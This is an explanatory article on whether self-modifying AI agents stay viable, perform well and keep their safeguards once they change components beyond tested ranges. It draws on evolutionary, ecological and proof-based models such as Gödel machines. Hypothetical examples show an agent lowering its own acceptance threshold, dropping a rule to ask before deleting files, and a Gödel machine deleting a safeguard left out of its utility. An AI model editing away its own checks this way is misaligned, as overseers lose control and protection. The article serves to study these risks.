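# Can a self-modifying AI keep working when its own parts are changed beyond the ranges they were tested in?

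## What self-modification is, and what it means to leave the tested range

Self-modification, in computing, is a change that a system makes to a part of itself that shapes its later behaviour. The part may be program code, stored memories, or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that hold what the network has learned. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, but it has become common practice only in the past few years, with the arrival of AI agents. In these programs, a large language model (a neural network that produces text) plans a task, calls other software and acts on the results. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 methods by which such agents modify themselves.

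Developers test a system in a particular state, with all its parts in place. When the system later changes one of those parts, it can end up in a state that nobody has tested. It may then work better, worse, or not at all, and the old test results are not enough to tell which.

### The parts a system can change

A component is a part that an editor can change while the other parts stay as they are. The editor is whatever writes the change, and it need not be the system that changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote new values into its own weights, but the copy that did the writing stayed fixed for the whole session, and its edits took effect only in the trial runs it requested. A stronger model can also edit a weaker one. This is self-modification only in a loose sense, but the same question applies to the edited system afterwards.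 One contributor to an online discussion, *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, describes all self-modification as "running a program that looks like yourself, with some changes".

A program modifies itself when it changes its own parts, not when it reacts differently to different data. Ordinary code is full of conditional branches ("if the file is empty, stop"), and the code stays the same whichever branch runs. Andrew Hodges notes in *Turing Sources* that the mathematician Alan Turing made this distinction at a London conference in September 1950. Learning counts as self-modification because it changes the system's own weights or memory. Gao and colleagues use a narrower term, "self-evolving agent", for an agent that changes itself in response to its own experience and with the aim of doing better later. A change can break a system whatever prompted it, so the broader definition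 is more useful for asking what still works.

Current systems can change at least seven kinds of component. All the examples below except the last, which is invented, come from Gao and colleagues and from *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that write software.

| Component | What it is | A change the system makes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before each task | SPO, a method for refining prompts, has a model compare pairs of its own outputs and reword its instructions to suit |
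| Memory | Notes that an agent keeps from one task to the next | Mem0 picks out facts from recent dialogue, then adds, merges or deletes entries |
| Tools | Other software that the agent can call | Voyager builds up a library of small programs that it can run again and combine |
| Agent code | The program around the model, which controls when the model runs and on what | The Self-Improving Coding Agent edits its own code |
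| Weights | The numbers inside the neural network | The Self-Challenging Agent sets itself problems and trains on its successful solutions |
| Learning rule | The procedure that turns experience into new weights or memories | AutoRule turns a model's written reasoning into rules that set the rewards in its training |
| Acceptance rule | The test that a change must pass before the system keeps it | An agent lowers the pass mark for its own edits from 90 correct answers in 100 to 80 |

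A change to the learning rule or the acceptance rule may have no immediate visible effect. The agent with the lower pass mark answers questions as before, and any damage comes later, from the edits it lets through. In some sessions, Fan and colleagues kept part of their acceptance rule out of the model's reach. The surrounding software tested each edit once on reserved practice problems that the model could not read, before the model submitted or withdrew it.

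The list could also include the software the agent runs on. *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* points to a package for the Julia programming language that inserts new behaviour into the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. It also points to BPF, which lets ordinary programs run code inside the core of the Linux operating system. Both work on existing software whose developers never planned for them.

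### Changed parts and changed inputs

Much of the work on whether AI systems are reliable concerns unfamiliar inputs: a camera system meets snow for the first time, or a chatbot gets a question in a rare dialect. Self-modification is a different problem, and the notation of Gao and colleagues makes the difference easy to see. They write an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W). Here Γ is the architecture, meaning the order in which things run, ψ is the language model or models, C is the context (prompt and memory) and W is the set of tools. Outside the agent stands an environment E, which supplies a goal g and everything the agent observes. An unfamiliar input is a new E or a new g with Π unchanged. Self-modification replaces Π itself:

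f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

where τ is the record of what the agent saw and did, r is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that produces the new system Π′.

Testing Π on a thousand tasks gives evidence about how Π will handle similar tasks. The results are evidence about Π′ only to the extent that Π′ shares the features of Π that determined them, and it is usually uncertain how far it does.

The boundary between inputs and components is blurry for prompts. A user's message is an input, but if the agent copies a sentence from it into its standing instructions, that sentence becomes part of a component. Persistence is a sensible criterion, and Gao and colleagues use it. They require an update to change how the agent acts after the current reply.

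The two kinds of change overlap inside the system, because one component's output is another's input. Suppose an agent's language model can read 8,000 words at once. The prompt takes up 1,000 of them and notes from memory 2,000. The agent lengthens its prompt to 4,000 words and tests the change with the old memory setting. Separately, it raises the allowance for notes to 5,000 words and tests that with the old prompt. Both tests pass, because the total is 6,000 words each time. With both changes in place, the total is 9,000 words, which is 1,000 more than the model can read.

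Neither test contained a mistake, but each held the other component at a setting it no longer has. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that "component tests do not compose". He proposes proving each component correct against a shared specification. In the example, that specification would need to limit the prompt and notes to 8,000 words combined, which someone would have to think to include.

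### How much the tests leave out

The tested range is the set of component settings, and combinations of settings, in which someone has checked the whole system. For most systems, it is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

A system with ten components, each with five possible settings, has 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. Engineers often test such a system by starting from one working combination and changing one component at a time. Each component has four other settings, so this takes 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 tests, which cover about one combination in 238,000. Testing every possible pair of changes adds 45 × 16 = 720 tests, for a total of 761. At one minute per test, the first 41 tests take less than an hour, while testing every combination would take more than 18 years.

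A combination drawn at random from the full set differs from the starting point in eight out of ten components, on average. The tests cover only combinations one or two changes away from the starting point. A system that makes one small change and stops probably stays near the tested combinations, but one that keeps each change and builds on it can be far from them after a dozen rounds, even if each change is small.

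These numbers can overstate the problem. Suppose the components do not affect one another, so that each setting changes the system's score by a fixed amount. Then 41 accurate tests are enough to work out the score of all 9.8 million combinations, because there are only 41 unknown quantities: the starting score and the effect of each of the 40 other settings. Untested combinations are a problem only when components are interdependent, meaning that the right setting of one depends on the settings of others. The 8,000-word limit makes the prompt and memory interdependent. How much of a problem untested combinations are therefore depends on how interdependent a real system's components are, which the number of combinations does not measure.

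### Three things that can survive or fail

There are three tests of whether a changed system still works, and it can pass one while failing another. The first is viability, which means that the system still runs and produces usable output, whatever the quality. The second is task performance, or how well it does the work. The third is whether its goals and safeguards survive, which means that it still pursues the goals its developers set and that the limits on its conduct still hold.

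In the example of the overfull model, the outcome depends on what the agent's code does with the surplus 1,000 words. If the code halts with an error, the agent has lost viability. If it cuts off the end of the notes, the agent still runs, but it loses some of what it had learned and performs worse. If it cuts off the start of the prompt, the effect depends on what was there. For example, if the agent loses a rule that it must ask a person before deleting files, it may finish its tasks as well as before, and probably faster.

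Common ways of scoring agents do not distinguish these outcomes. Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving agent's objective as maximizing its total utility score over a series of tasks. Losing a safeguard does not lower that total unless the score includes the safeguard. Fan and colleagues give an answer 1 if the model finishes within its length limit and gets the result right, and 0 otherwise, so a model that rambles endlessly and one that promptly gives a wrong answer both get 0. To distinguish the two, they also count the answers that hit the limit.

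They also use a paired test, which runs the changed and unchanged systems on the same tasks with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness in a model's output. A paired test can expose regressions, which are tasks the system got right before a change and fails after it. Say a system solved 60 problems out of 100 before an edit and solves 62 after it. It may have gained two problems and lost none, or gained 22 and lost 20, which would be much less reassuring.

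*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* argues that keeping and reusing an update shows only that an agent can adapt. Showing that the update reliably improves the agent requires evaluating the agent afterward.

### Turing's version of the question

Turing raised the possibility in a public lecture on 20 February 1947, before any electronic computer of the modern kind was running. The lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), described the machine he was designing, the Automatic Computing Engine, whose programs were "instruction tables". Towards the end he asked his audience to suppose that the initial tables could modify themselves "if good reason arose". After some time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", yet one would have to admit that the machine was still doing "very worthwhile calculations".

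Turing's main supposition was that the machine would still do worthwhile calculations after changing its own instructions. He said only that it might "possibly" still produce the type of result its builders first wanted, more efficiently. This is close to the distinction between task performance and goals. He did not say what would count as a good reason for a change, or who would judge it. Fan and colleagues open their paper with his sentence that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for learning from experience, but they omit its ending, "this of course does not get us very far".

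In the lecture, Turing also described a planned library of standard tables that many other tables would use, such as one for interpolation (estimating a value that lies between known ones). Sharing tables would save labour, but it would also make programs depend on one another. If one program rewrote the interpolation table for its own use, every other program that used the table would get the new version too. As a safeguard, programmers were to have the machine frequently check equations that should hold if all was well. If a check failed, the machine would stop and display which one had failed. These checks could catch only faults that violated an equation someone had thought to include.

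### Crystalline and fluid parts

Whether a change does harm depends largely on which part of the program it alters. Some parts are crystalline, meaning that a slight change breaks the whole program. For example, a program that verifies mathematical proofs starts from a few axioms, and a small change to one of them will probably make its verdicts worthless. Other parts are fluid, meaning that they tolerate small changes. Most programs periodically clear unused memory, and doing this somewhat more or less often only makes the program a little slower or faster. Many parts lie in between.

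This contrast suggests letting a system change its fluid parts while locking its crystalline ones. But the fluid parts would then need enough influence for a new insight to substantially change what the system does, and parts with that much influence may not be so harmless. Even a fluid setting can be pushed too far. Changing how often a memory routine runs is usually harmless, but running it after every instruction will bring the program close to a standstill.

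### Two expectations

People who think about self-modifying systems tend to start from one of two expectations.

One view is that large changes an AI makes to itself will mostly fail, because the parts of a complicated system fit one another closely. Everyday software gives this view some support. *Conscientious Software*, an essay on complexity in programming, takes "how brittle most software is" as evidence that ambitious systems often exceed their builders' abilities. The risk of failure also grows with the number of parts changed. If each of ten changed components independently had a 90% chance of still fitting the rest, all ten would fit only about 35% of the time.

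The other view is that most changes may be bad, but that this doesn't matter much because a capable system can try each change on a copy, measure the result and discard the failures. If one change in a hundred is an improvement, a system that tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Such trials are easy in software, unlike in biology or mechanical engineering, because the original stays intact when a copy breaks.

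The two views are compatible, but they differ on how good the tests are. If one change in a hundred is good, as before, and the test passes every good change but also passes just 2% of the bad ones, then out of 10,000 candidates the system keeps 100 good changes and 198 bad ones. About two thirds of the changes it keeps are harmful. A test made up entirely of tasks would also pass the agent that no longer asks before it deletes files.

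## Mathematical models of systems with interdependent parts

The expectation that large changes mostly fail rests on a claim about interdependence. Biologists, ecologists and physicists have studied such claims since at least 1930, and four of their models are useful here. None of the models describes a computer program, so whether their results apply to a self-modifying AI depends on how well their assumptions fit it.

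### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher asked how often a random mutation improves an organism that is already fairly well adapted. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) sets out his reasoning. An organism has n traits, so its state is a point in n-dimensional space, at distance z from the best possible point. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point. For a machine, the traits would be its adjustable settings.

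The answer takes only a little geometry. Let a be the distance that the change carries the system straight towards the optimum, with the rest of the movement going sideways. By Pythagoras, the square of the new distance is z² − 2za + r². The change therefore helps only if a is greater than r²/2z, because the gain has to make up for the sideways movement. When the direction is random and n is large, a follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation (its typical size) of r/√n. Dividing the required gain by the typical size gives r√n/2z, and the probability that a change helps is

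P ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With n = 100 dimensions and a distance to the optimum of z = 1, a change of size 0.1 helps only if it moves the system more than 0.005 in the direction of the optimum. Movement in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the requirement is half a standard deviation, and about 31% of such changes meet it. A change of size 0.4 has to move the system 0.08, which is two standard deviations, and only about 2% help. With 10,000 dimensions, only about three in ten million changes of size 0.1 help. Extremely small changes help almost half the time, whatever n is.

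A change is also less likely to help as the system gets closer to the optimum. A change of size 0.1 helps 31% of the time at the original distance from the optimum, but only 2% of the time at a quarter of that distance.

The formula gives the probability that a change improves the system, not that the system survives it, so it isn't strong support for the pessimists. A typical change of size 0.4 leaves the system at a distance of about √(1 + 0.16), or 1.08, from the optimum, which is slightly worse than before. The model contains no boundary beyond which the system stops working, so it doesn't address viability. A system that discards unhelpful changes would need about three attempts on average to find a helpful change of size 0.1 and about 44 to find one of size 0.4, both of which are manageable for software.

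Hwang and colleagues note that later biologists qualified Fisher's conclusion because chance often eliminates a mutation with a tiny benefit before it can spread, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. Chance can similarly hide small improvements when a self-modifying system tests its changes. If the system solves 60% of problems and the test has 100 of them, luck alone typically moves the score by about five percentage points, which would hide a gain of half a point.

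Fisher's geometric model may not fit a designed system well. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, describe its assumptions: the traits are independent, there is a single optimum, and every mutation can affect every trait. The last assumption is a poor match for software, because few edits to a program affect everything. The optimum may also move. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, found that when it does, more dimensions lead to larger adaptive steps, the reverse of the result for a fixed optimum.

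Hwang and colleagues warn against treating n as a measure of how complex a system is, because even an organism with one trait can have a complicated set of good and bad combinations of changes. Suppose a setting is 1.0 too low, and two available changes each raise it by 0.9. Either change alone brings it within 0.1 of the optimum, but both together overshoot by 0.8, so each change helps on its own and hurts once the other has been made. In their model, the effect of one change generally depends more on the others as the system gets near the optimum, although conflicts like this one do not simply become more common there.

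Neural networks give a direct test of the simplest reading, in which n is the number of weights. In a network with a billion weights, a random change would have to be as short as 1/31,600 of the distance to the optimum to have a 31% chance of helping. Larger networks should therefore be harder to improve with random changes. But *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that random changes that improve performance on a task were very rare around the weights of small models and made up a substantial fraction of the neighbourhood around those of large, well-trained models. This may be because performance on a task depends on far fewer directions than there are weights, or because many different settings of the weights work equally well.

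*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a later, less favourable test. A search sampled 300 random weight changes at several sizes, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of problems, and scored those again on tasks not used in the selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search found changes that still helped in 12 of 18 models. On average, only a fifth of the 20 selected changes held up. For the three behaviours that depended on the narrowest ranges of weights, none of the selected changes held up in any model. Random changes to large networks are therefore much more likely to help than a naive use of Fisher's formula implies, but most of the changes that scored best at first were not real improvements.

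The size of the change still matters in large networks. Evolution strategies are training methods that try many random weight changes and combine them according to their scores. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the combined update approaches the ordinary direction of improvement if the noise on each weight shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. This keeps the overall size of each random change small.

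### May's stability criterion

Fisher's model has no feedback, so the system stays where a change puts it. In many systems, one part's reaction provokes a reaction from another, and a small disturbance can grow. The ecologist Robert May studied this in 1972, when most ecologists believed that large, complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones.

Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, describe his set-up. There are S species at an equilibrium, a state in which their numbers would stay constant if nothing disturbed them. Each species returns towards its normal level at a rate of 1. It also affects any other given species with probability C, and the strength of that effect comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The system is stable if it returns to equilibrium after any small disturbance. May showed that a large system of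 this kind is almost certain to be unstable when σ√(SC) is greater than 1. To be stable, it needs

σ√(SC) < 1

Suppose two components each settle back at a rate of 1, and each pushes the other in the direction of its own displacement with strength a. A disturbance passing back and forth between them dies away if a is 0.5, but grows if a is 1.5 because each push returns stronger than it left. In a large system, each component receives pushes from about SC others. Because these pushes are random and partly cancel, their combined strength grows with the square root of SC. May's criterion compares this combined strength with the rate at which each component settles.

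With 100 components and a one in ten chance of a link, √(SC) is √10, or about 3.16, so the interaction strength σ has to be below 0.316. With 400 components and the same C, that limit halves to 0.158. A self-modifying system could therefore become unstable by adding components. Suppose the system of 100 has σ = 0.285, so that σ√(SC) is 0.9 and it is stable. Adding 25 components with links of the same kind raises σ√(SC) to about 1.01, just over the threshold of 1, even though each new component could look harmless on its own.

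The result depends heavily on the links being random. If one component pushes the other up while the other pushes it down, their loop damps itself and the pair is stable at any strength. Allesina and Tang calculated how the types of links change the stability limit in large systems. When every link is predator–prey, helping one side and harming the other, σ√(SC) can reach about 2.75. When the links are a mixture of mutual help and mutual harm, the limit is about 0.61. For σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, random systems reach the limit at 40 species, predator–prey systems at about 304, and the mixture at about 15.

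Realistic structure did not always make systems more stable. In one set of simulations, Allesina and Tang looked for the largest system that was stable at least half the time. Random systems reached 26 species, and unstructured predator–prey systems reached 148. When they arranged the predator–prey links according to the niche model, a standard model of food webs, the maximum fell to 75.

A designer can go further by letting components influence one another in one direction only, with no path back. Then no loop can amplify a disturbance, and the system is stable in May's sense however strong the links are. A thousand programs, each reading the last one's output, can therefore pass a stability test that a thousand randomly connected programs might well fail. A disturbance may still grow on its way down the chain before it fades.

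Allesina and Tang point out that their criteria apply to any system of differential equations at an equilibrium, not just to ecosystems. A group of controllers that continuously adjust one another fits this description, but a program that reads a file and prints a result does not. An agent whose notes shape its next set of notes fits only loosely, because it has feedback but changes in separate steps and may never reach an equilibrium. Instability here means that the system leaves its equilibrium, which need not break it, because it may reach another equilibrium where it works.

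### Kauffman's NK model

The NK model describes the search for a better arrangement of interdependent parts, whereas May's criterion concerns whether a given arrangement is stable. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues Levin and Weinberger proposed the NK model in the late 1980s, according to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025).

A system has N components, each with two possible settings. Each component contributes a number, usually drawn at random between 0 and 1, that depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. The system's score is the average of these numbers. People often picture the combinations of settings as places on a map, where altitude is the score and neighbouring places differ in one component. A peak is a combination that no single change can improve.

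This example uses hand-picked contributions instead of random ones. Three programs pass data around in a circle, and each can use an old or a new file format. With K = 0, a program contributes 0.6 in the old format and 0.8 in the new one, whichever formats the others use. With K = 1, its contribution also depends on the format of the next program in the circle. It contributes 0.6 if both use the old format, 0.8 if both use the new one, and 0.3 if they differ.

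| Programs using the new format | Score with K = 0 | Score with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Two | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With K = 0, every switch to the new format raises the score, and a system that makes one change at a time reaches the highest score. With K = 1, the same system stays with the old format because the first switch lowers its score by a third. Testing every pair of switches doesn't help either. Only an editor that changes all three programs together finds the better arrangement.

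The number of peaks grows as K rises. At the maximum, K = N − 1, changing one component gives every component a new random contribution to the score, so neighbouring combinations have unrelated scores. A combination is a peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours, which in this case happens with probability 1/(N + 1). A system with 20 components therefore has about 50,000 peaks among its 2^20 combinations. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) notes that a search that makes one improvement at a time is short in this case and probably ends on a peak that is only local. Testing one combination also gives no information about the next, whereas with K = 0, testing the starting combination and each single change to it is enough to predict the score of every combination.

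Most real systems presumably lie between these extremes, and some interdependence can be useful. *On Sexual Selection* (2021), which simulates evolution in the NK model, describes more peaks at higher scores as K rises from zero through low values. Interdependent parts that suit one another can perform better than independent parts, but someone has to find the right combination.

Finding the best combination can be extremely hard. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) cites a proof that, once K is 2 or more, checking whether the best combination beats a given score is NP-complete. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. But the proof concerns the worst cases of finding the best combination, and a self-modifying system usually needs only a combination better than its present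 one.

How much the editor can change in one move also affects where a search gets stuck. *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* (2022) found that inversions, mutations that reverse a stretch of a genome, make higher peaks reachable. Similarly, an editor that can rewrite all three programs in one session can abandon the old format. Larger moves can do more damage if they fail, but the NK model leaves out this risk because every combination has a score and none crashes.

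### Highly optimized tolerance

Fisher, May and Kauffman all started from random changes or random links, but engineers and training procedures don't produce random systems. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle show how careful design can make a system less safe to alter.

Carlson and Doyle modeled a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each cell is empty or has a tree. If a spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after a spark lands. In a randomly planted forest, the yield rises with density up to a critical density and then drops, because the trees join into one huge cluster. They instead planted trees one at a time, each where it would most increase the expected yield, given where sparks usually land. The resulting forests were much denser than this critical density, with yields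 above 0.9. Lines of empty cells served as firebreaks, close together where sparks were common and far apart where they were rare.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows the drawback of this tuning. A plantation has 1,000 trees, and its owner can afford enough firebreaks to divide it into 11 blocks. A fire burns the whole block it starts in and no others. If 99% of sparks land in the eastern half, the best plan is to divide that half into ten blocks of 50 trees and leave the western half as one block of 500. Fires then burn an average of 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 500 = 54.5 trees, compared with about 91 for eleven equal blocks, but a fire that starts in the western half burns 500.

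If the weather changes and half the sparks land in the west, the tuned plantation loses 275 trees per fire, while the equal blocks still lose 91. If the weather stays the same but somebody forgets the firebreak between the large block and its eastern neighbour, the tuned plantation's average loss nearly doubles, from 54.5 trees to 104.5.

Carlson and Doyle found that their tuned forests were highly sensitive to a changed pattern of sparks and to gaps in the firebreaks, while small changes to a random forest did not alter its distribution of fires. They see the same pattern in engineered systems such as computer networks, which cope well with the loss of a router but are very sensitive to bugs in the network software.

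The missing firebreak is the closer parallel to self-modification. Developers tune an AI system against varied inputs, which correspond to the sparks. A change to one of the system's parts is a different kind of disturbance, so a system that copes with odd inputs may not cope with altered parts. A system that repeatedly tunes itself to the same tests could also become more fragile with each round, even as its scores rise, because it keeps shifting its protection towards the cases in those tests.

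Engineers commonly guard against such losses by accepting less than the peak yield, a practice Carlson and Doyle mention. The plantation's owner could use nine eastern blocks and divide the western half in two. The expected loss would rise by three trees, to 57.5, but the loss after the change in weather would fall from 275 to 153. Designers can also include alterations among the disturbances they prepare for. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review, says that complex systems can be surprisingly sensitive to small disturbances if neither design nor evolution has prepared them for these.

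Carlson and Doyle also write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". The model shows that tuning can create fragility, but only experiments can measure how fragile a particular program or network is.

### Near-decomposability and modularity

Interdependence does less harm when parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. The economist Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, and in 1962 he argued that complex systems often have this form. Engineers call the groups modules and design software this way.

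Modules help in the NK example because an editor can deal with each one separately. Take ten independent circles of three programs, with the K = 1 scores in the table. Each circle has two peaks, one with all old programs and one with all new, so the whole system has 2^10, or 1,024, peaks. An editor that knows which programs form each circle can try all eight combinations in each one and find the best of the system's roughly one billion combinations in at most 80 tests. The number of peaks is a poor guide to difficulty when the editor knows how the parts are grouped.

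Under May's criterion, dividing a system into separate groups helps when the system grows. A randomly connected system of 100 components with C = 0.1 has about ten links per component. Dividing it into ten separate, fully linked groups of ten leaves the number of links almost the same, and σ still has to stay below roughly 0.316. Adding 30 more such groups barely changes that limit, whereas it would drop to 0.158 in a randomly connected system of 400 components with the same C. Each extra group raises the chance that at least one is unstable, but the disturbance stays inside that group.

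In Fisher's model, modules keep changes small by limiting how many settings an edit shifts. An edit that shifts each of 100 settings by about 0.04 has a total length of 0.4 and helps about 2% of the time. An edit that shifts just ten settings by the same amount has a length of about 0.13 and helps roughly a quarter of the time. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* adds modules to Fisher's model by having each mutation affect only one of two traits, each with its own set of underlying traits. The share of helpful mutations then depends on how well the affected module performs, so a poor module can be easy to improve even when the rest of the organism is nearly perfect.

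Modularity can also arise without a designer. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* reports simulations in which 1,296 of 1,368 networks were more modular than expected by chance. Those networks became complex by accumulating mutations with restricted effects. This is encouraging for people who hope that trained systems have separable parts, though simulated evolving networks are quite different from language models.

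The weak point is that the modules are only nearly independent. An agent's prompt and memory may be separate files written by separate routines, but they share limited space in the model's input, so lengthening one leaves less room for the other. Shared resources like this are easy to overlook when dividing a system into modules.

### Editors that do not change things at random

One objection to Fisher's model is that programmers, and AI systems that write programs, don't make random changes. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian mutation, which has no bias towards improvement, from some engineering methods of optimization, which adjust their changes to favour directions that worked before.

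An editor that knows even roughly which direction the optimum lies in can do much better than random change. With n = 100 and z = 1, a change of size 0.4 helps if its direction is within about 78 degrees of the direction to the optimum. Random directions in 100 dimensions are typically within 6 degrees of a right angle to it, so only 2% of them qualify. An editor that was always 70 degrees off would succeed every time with changes of the same size. Fisher's percentages assume random directions, so they do not apply to an intelligent editor.

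Even informed changes to a program often fail to improve it. In *MadEvolve* (2026), language models proposed changes to programs used in cosmology. About 28% of the changes from the most capable models improved the program, as did 26% of those from lighter models. This success rate is workable if the system can test each change and discard those that don't help.

An editor can also aim its changes only at properties it measures or understands. If it tries to raise a task score, it may not know how its edits affect a safeguard that the score leaves out. For that safeguard, its edits could be no better than random changes, or even worse if the safeguard slows the work down and removing it raises the score.

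### Redundancy and the fragility of hardware

A related dispute concerns fully autonomous AI, a hypothetical system that would maintain and replace its own hardware without human help. One argument is that such a system would be more rigid than a living body. If a transistor in a series circuit fails, the whole circuit stops, and the chip fails once it runs out of spare circuits. Cells in a body move about, heal and take over from one another, so the body can often work around an injury. On this view, fixed, standard parts make machines fast and consistent but also less flexible.

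Critics reply that this reflects how people build chips today, and that a capable AI could design hardware with more spare capacity if it accepted somewhat slower processing. They also ask how severe the trade-off is, since a limit may never matter in practice. One critic suggests that redundancy could keep a central controller permanently unchanged while the parts it manages adapt.

The critics have the better case on accidental faults. If a part fails 10% of the time and copies of it fail independently, a majority vote among three copies gives a wrong result only 2.8% of the time. This takes three times the hardware, which is a design choice much like accepting less than peak yield. But if the system writes the same faulty edit into all three copies, they fail together and the vote doesn't catch the error.

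The other side replies that a stored copy can be used to repair a flipped bit in a file because it shows what the file should contain, but no such reference exists for code that is supposed to change. An error may also lie in how several pieces of code work together. Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, adds that a control algorithm works only through digital processing, while evolution acts through all the interactions between a system's components and their surroundings. These arguments are a reason to expect redundancy to miss some errors, but they don't show how many or how serious those errors would be.

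A controller that never changes can also leave a system performing worse than if none of its parts had changed. For example, if one of the three programs stays on the old file format while the other two move to the new one, the score is 0.47, lower than if all three had stayed on the old format.

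## Arguments from proof: when a system can guarantee its next version

A mathematical proof could show in advance whether a change is bad, whereas modules and spare parts only limit the damage from a bad change. A proof covers every state that fits its assumptions, including states that nobody has tested. Some researchers have therefore designed systems that change themselves only after proving that the change is good.

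### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the best-known design, which is mathematical rather than a working product. The machine starts with two programs that share its processor. One, the problem solver, acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for changes to the machine that provably help.

The machine also stores a list of axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. They include the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, as well as axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings in enough detail to work out what would happen if it ran a given program. The examples in the last column below are invented.

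| Axioms | What they describe | How they could fail after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the machine's memory changes from one step to the next | New code overheats the processor, which starts to make errors |
| Reward | What each instruction or action costs, and which inputs count as reward | An outside service raises its price once the machine uses it heavily |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs | People phrase their requests differently for the new version |
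| Initial state | The exact program the machine starts with | A memory fault alters the program, which no longer matches its description |
| Utility | The goal, such as total expected reward | The new version earns reward in a way its designers did not foresee |

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or read part of the machine's memory and record what is there. They have no way to add a line that doesn't follow. Alongside the proof, they write a candidate program that would carry out the change. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has the form

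u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

where u is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. The machine checks that time t has not already passed, sets a single bit from 0 to 1, and hands control to the candidate program. That program may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better change later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This leads to Schmidhuber's main theorem, that if the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. A change that raised reward today but ruined the machine's later changes would not qualify.

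The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one. This rule protects only what the utility function contains. Schmidhuber notes that if the machine could earn the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. It could also delete a safeguard that its designers had left out of the utility function.

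The search is also extremely slow. The longer a proof-writing program is, the smaller its share of the search time. In a language with 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^20. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10^23 steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce these delays, but it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof for that rewrite.

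### How untested components enter a proof

Proof works best for ordinary software. Suppose the machine is about to replace its sorting routine with one that has never run. The hardware axioms specify what every instruction does, so a proof can show, without any testing, that the new routine sorts every possible list correctly.

Other components have axioms that come from measurement. Suppose engineers test an agent's memory search with up to 10,000 notes, then give the agent an axiom that a search always takes less than a second. The agent proves that it should keep every note forever, because more notes help and searches stay fast. Each step of the proof is valid, but the proof applies the axiom to far more notes than anyone tested. A year later the agent has five million notes, each search takes a minute, and it misses its deadlines.

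A more careful axiom would apply only to memories of up to 10,000 notes. Schmidhuber's example of a hardware axiom has similar conditions. In it, a counter goes up by one each cycle if it has not reached its maximum and the program does not jump elsewhere. With the careful axiom, the agent could not prove that the larger memory would help, so it would leave its memory as it was. This is much safer, but the agent can then leave the tested range only where somebody has a reliable general law for the component.

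Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false. For example, the claim that searches always take less than a second is false, even though it contradicts nothing else on the list. A proof guarantees how the new version will behave in the real world only if the axioms it uses are true there.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with some probability. But a change to the machine can alter those probabilities. In some memory chips, reading one row of cells repeatedly and rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so new software could raise the error rate above the one assumed in its proof.

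### The Löbian obstacle

Even if the axioms are true, a problem arises when the new version will also rely on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A later research proposal, *seeking collaborators*, calls a set of properties tiling if no self-modification will change them when an agent and its successor both have them. A safeguard that tiled would survive any number of rewrites.

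An agent usually can't check its successor's actions one by one. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, considers successors far more intelligent than the agent that builds them. If the agent could predict everything such a successor would do, it would have little need for the successor. The agent has to rely instead on the successor's method of choosing actions.

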